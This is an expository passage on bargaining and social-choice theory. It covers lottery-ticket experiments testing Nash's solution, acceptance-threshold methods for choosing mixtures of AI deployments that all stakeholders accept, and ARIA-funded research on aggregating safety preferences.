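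A rule can also work directly from people's preferences over lotteries. In *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992) restated Nash's solution in everyday language and extended it to people who don't maximise expected utility. Grant and Kajii explain in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory* that the restated problem describes the players by their preferences over lotteries between agreements and the fallback.

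Suppose the grocer objects to (0.6, 0.6) and insists on (0.8, 0.4), at some risk that the talks collapse. The grocer benefits from insisting only if that risk is below 1/3, because 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The pharmacist would rather hold out for (0.6, 0.6) than give in as long as the risk is below 1/2, because 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The pharmacist will accept the greater risk, so the objection fails. Every other objection to (0.6, 0.6), by either person, fails in the same way.

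These comparisons involve only overall satisfaction probabilities, so the grocer makes the same choices whether the label is p₁ or √p₁. For pass/fail requirements, Nash's solution in this form needs only monotonicity and reduction. We need the expected-utility form to replace the comparisons of risk with a product of gains.

### Testing Nash's theory with lottery tickets

An experimenter has to know the bargainers' utilities to test Nash's theory. In 1975 Nydegger and Owen assumed that utility was proportional to money. In one treatment, ten pairs of students divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one student and two cents to the other. On that assumption, Nash's solution gives each student 30 chips. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the student with the one-cent chips and 20 to the other, so that each received 40 cents. According to the teaching slides *Nash Bargaining*, such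 designs didn't persuade game theorists, because the theory attributes all differences between people to differences in utility and the experiments assumed those differences away.

Roth and Malouf (1979) avoided the assumption by using the binary lottery procedure in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*. Two players bargained by computer over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket added one percentage point to its holder's chance of winning a personal prize, and both players got nothing if they failed to agree. If the prize has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, a player's expected utility is their probability of winning. Changing the size of a prize changes only b, so Nash's solution gives each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes are.

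Each player played four games against different opponents. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prizes, and in eleven pairs, each knew both players' prizes. The table shows the average number of tickets player 1 received minus the average for player 2. Nash's solution predicts a difference of zero in every case.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 could receive | Difference that equalises expected money | Average, own prize known | Average, both prizes known |
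|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 0 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100 | 50 | −2.5 | 34.6 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 50 | 2.5 | 21.6 |

Players who knew only their own prizes divided the tickets almost equally. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. A difference of 34.6 is a split of about 67 to 33, which is roughly two thirds of the way from an equal division of tickets to one that gives both players equal expected winnings.

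The Heidelberg experiment showed that people making individual choices often don't treat tickets as the procedure assumes, which weakens the claim that the experimenters knew the players' utilities. But both groups bargained over the same tickets and prizes, so a general dislike of variation in tickets doesn't explain why they reached different agreements.

Players who know both prizes can also make arguments that other players can't. A 1981 experiment by Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested whether this explains the effect. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that the experimenters expressed prizes in "chips" with a cash value. Some players knew how many chips the other stood to win but not what those chips were worth. They could make the same arguments about chips that others had made about money, but they still divided the tickets roughly equally,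 and agreements shifted only when players knew the cash values.

### The $20 and $5 prizes

In a follow-up experiment, Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, separated the effects of each player's knowledge. One player could win $20 and the other $5, so equal expected winnings of $4 would require 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player. The experimenters varied who knew both prizes and whether each player knew what the other had learned.

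The agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. According to Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, they clustered around 50–50 when the $5 player did not know. When that player did know, they moved more than halfway towards equal expected winnings, giving the $5 player more than 65 tickets on average. If only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the larger one. Many $5 players suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for 50–50. These 50–50 agreements are hard to explain as a simple wish to be fair, because the $20 players could have revealed their prizes.

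Many pairs failed to agree at all. The slides give the disagreement rates.

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other had learned | Players did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

Nash's solution predicts no disagreements, since both players gain from any split that gives each some tickets. Crawford suggests that players use shared ideas of fairness to coordinate. Disagreement is more likely when the players' information supports more than one idea of fairness, such as equal tickets and equal money.

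Roth and Schoumaker tested the role of expectations directly, using prizes of $40 and $10 that both players knew. For the first 15 of 25 games, some participants unknowingly played against a computer that led them to expect either an equal split or a split that favoured the $10 player. In the last ten games, they played against other participants from the same group and could see each opponent's recent results. Players with different expectations received different payoffs, even though the prizes and feasible agreements were the same.

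These results contradict the further assumption that an agreement depends only on the feasible utilities and the fallback, not the affine claim about one person. A player can always prefer more tickets to fewer and still consider the other player's prize when deciding what to demand or expect.

### When the stakes are unequal

Nash's solution is designed not to depend on the size of the stakes. It still gives (0.6, 0.6) if the grocer risks losing some lettuce and the pharmacist risks leaving a patient without medicine, because pass/fail preferences don't show how bad failure is.

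The $5 player gained tickets when both players knew the prizes. The experiments therefore show that people who know the stakes may take them into account, but not that they favour the person with more at stake. A planner who maximised total expected winnings would instead give all 100 tickets to the $20 player.

Suppose a missed delivery costs the grocer $1,000 and the pharmacist $4,000. Minimising the total expected cost favours the pharmacist and selects K, with probabilities (0.4, 0.8). Giving both people the same expected saving over the fallback favours the grocer and selects (0.84, 0.36), where each saves $640 on average. Giving both the same expected cost would require (0.36, 0.84), which lies just beyond K. All three rules use the same dollar figures, so measuring both people's stakes in dollars does not settle how to divide the probability.

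If the grocer and the pharmacist could pay each other, bargaining might reveal how much each delivery is worth to them. But they would then care about money as well as whether their requirements are satisfied. A richer pharmacist might also offer more just because money matters less to them.

### Acceptance thresholds

Another approach is to ask each person for the lowest satisfaction probability they would accept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies a general version of this problem. Each stakeholder assigns a utility to every available deployment and accepts a random mixture of deployments if its expected utility to them reaches their threshold. The aim is to find a mixture that everyone accepts, or to show that none exists.

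In one of their examples, three people evaluate three deployments. We can read the utilities as satisfaction probabilities.

| Person | Deployment 1 | Deployment 2 | Deployment 3 | Threshold | Mixture (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.320 |

At least one person rejects each deployment on its own, but all three accept the mixture.

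Under expected utility, the mixtures that a person accepts form a half-space: all the mixtures on one side of a flat boundary, including the boundary itself. Choo and colleagues rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for this. With a pass/fail requirement, the law of total probability is enough. If the engineers choose deployment j with probability xⱼ, and it succeeds with probability pⱼ, the overall success probability is

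p = x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + … + xₘpₘ.

Here the subscripts refer to deployments, and p is linear in the weights regardless of anyone's preferences. If a person accepts a mixture exactly when p is at least t, the acceptable mixtures therefore form a half-space, even if the person's preferences violate independence. For example, someone who considers all policies with p of at least 0.98 equally good, and all other policies equally bad, violates independence but still has such a threshold.

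Suppose the threshold is 0.98 and the engineers mix policies C and A. If x is the weight on C, the condition is

0.99x + 0.90(1 − x) ≥ 0.98,

so x must be at least 8/9. Averaging a curved score gives the wrong answer. On the "number of nines" scale, A scores 1, C scores 2 and the threshold is about 1.70. The average of the scores reaches 1.70 with a weight of only 0.70 on C. That mixture succeeds with probability 0.963, so it fails nearly twice as often as the threshold allows.

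The formula also requires the random choice to be independent of anything that affects success. Choo and colleagues mention routing 90% of traffic to a high-performance model and 10% to a robust fallback. If operators send the hardest requests to the fallback, its success rate on them may differ from its overall rate, and the operators need the rate for those requests.

A threshold on p requires less of the scale than Nash's solution does, because any increasing change of scale moves the threshold along with the score, so the same options still pass. The table uses the grocer and the pharmacist again and assumes that each requires a probability of at least 0.5. The pharmacist's score is always p₂, and the sum weights the two scores equally.

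| Grocer's score | Largest sum | Largest product of gains | Acceptable to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | All mixtures tie | (0.600, 0.600) | p₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 100p₁ | J | (0.600, 0.600) | p₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| √p₁ | K | (0.556, 0.644) | p₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| p₁² | J | (0.686, 0.514) | p₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 |

The thresholds leave a range of acceptable mixtures, so the planner still needs a way to choose one. The deterministic algorithm of Choo and colleagues breaks ties by giving as much weight as possible to the deployment listed first. If J comes first, the algorithm proposes J, the pharmacist rejects it, and the algorithm uses the pharmacist's answers about other mixtures to find the pharmacist's threshold. It then proposes (0.7, 0.5), which both accept. If K comes first, the result is (0.5, 0.7). The list order therefore determines who gets the extra 0.2, although the algorithm is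 designed only to find an acceptable mixture.

If both people demand 0.7, no mixture satisfies them, because their probabilities add up to only 1.2. Choo and colleagues take this to mean that the menu needs better options. With many stakeholders, a planner might instead look for the mixture that satisfies the most people. Choo and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard even when the planner knows everyone's utilities and thresholds, so no known efficient method works in all cases.

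### Finding a threshold from yes-or-no answers

The algorithm receives only people's decisions to accept or reject each proposal. To learn one person's half-space, it first tests each deployment alone. It then repeatedly halves the range of mixtures between a rejected deployment and an accepted one to find the point where the answer changes. With m deployments, it may need up to m − 1 of these searches.

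With a pass/fail requirement, engineers who already know each deployment's satisfaction probability need only one search, because only t is unknown. The probabilities between A and C span 0.09, so seven questions locate the threshold to within about 0.0007.

The method can fail if someone doesn't use a single probability. A cautious stakeholder who demands at least 0.95 on both the dry and the waxed floor rejects policies G and H, since each reaches only 0.91 on one floor. The same stakeholder accepts a mixture with weight between 4/9 and 5/9 on G, because it reaches 0.95 on both floors. But the algorithm stops once a person has rejected every deployment individually, since a half-space that contains none of them contains no mixture of them. It would wrongly report that nothing is acceptable to this stakeholder. The engineers could avoid this by treating each floor as a separate requirement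 with its own half-space.

### Research funded by ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, runs the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. In October 2024 it offered £3.4 million for two to six teams to study how such systems should fit into society. The topics included bargaining methods for people with irreconcilable goals, risk tolerances and preferences. ARIA's two examples were combining several "reach-avoid" specifications (reach a goal, avoid a danger) into one score for each trajectory, and searching the Pareto frontier for a policy that implements a bargaining solution.

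These approaches can lead to different policies. A trajectory score could give w₁ points if the grocer's pallet arrives on time and w₂ points if the pharmacist's does. Its expected value is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, the weighted sum whose weights aren't determined by preferences. The product of gains is not the expected value of any trajectory score, because it can be higher for a mixture than for either of its components. A planner who already knows that Nash's solution is (0.6, 0.6) can choose equal weights so that this pair maximises the expected score, but J and K then maximise it too. An algorithm that maximises the expected score could therefore return J and leave the pharmacist with the fallback probability of 0.2.

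ARIA funded six teams, including one led by Markus Brill on combining people's safety preferences. Paul Goldberg, a member of that team, is one of the three researchers who did the work on acceptance thresholds, which ARIA also funded.

In the ARIA-funded paper *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), including Brill, ask which options a society should consent to when each person reports a utility for every option and a threshold. One of their rules, the disapproval veto core, gives groups blocking power in proportion to their size. For example, ten people out of a hundred can block an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer the same set of options to it, and that set makes up more than 90% of the menu.

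Suppose the menu is the whole line from J to K, and the grocer and the pharmacist each demand a probability of at least 0.7. Each makes up half the group, so each can block an unacceptable mixture if more than half the line is better for them. The grocer blocks every mixture with p₁ below 0.7, and the pharmacist blocks every mixture with p₂ below 0.5. Only the midpoint, (0.7, 0.5), remains. The rule selects it even though no mixture meets both thresholds.

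This answer doesn't depend on the utility scales, because the rule uses only rankings and approvals, but it does depend on the menu. If the engineers remove every mixture with p₁ above 0.8, the midpoint moves to (0.6, 0.6), even though the rule had chosen none of the removed options. Nash's fourth condition excludes this kind of change. Someone who can add or remove options could therefore shift the result.

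Dong and colleagues test their rules on five datasets, including political elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas. On every dataset, rules that can violate one of the paper's principles in theory also violate it in practice. Like the work on acceptance thresholds, their approach identifies acceptable options but leaves the choice among them to a later stage.

Since these grants began, ARIA has changed the programme's direction. Its updated thesis of May 2026 focuses on cybersecurity and tools for mathematical assurance, and Dalrymple has moved from programme director to technical advisor. ARIA has also cancelled the planned second round of applications in physical systems like the warehouse robot.
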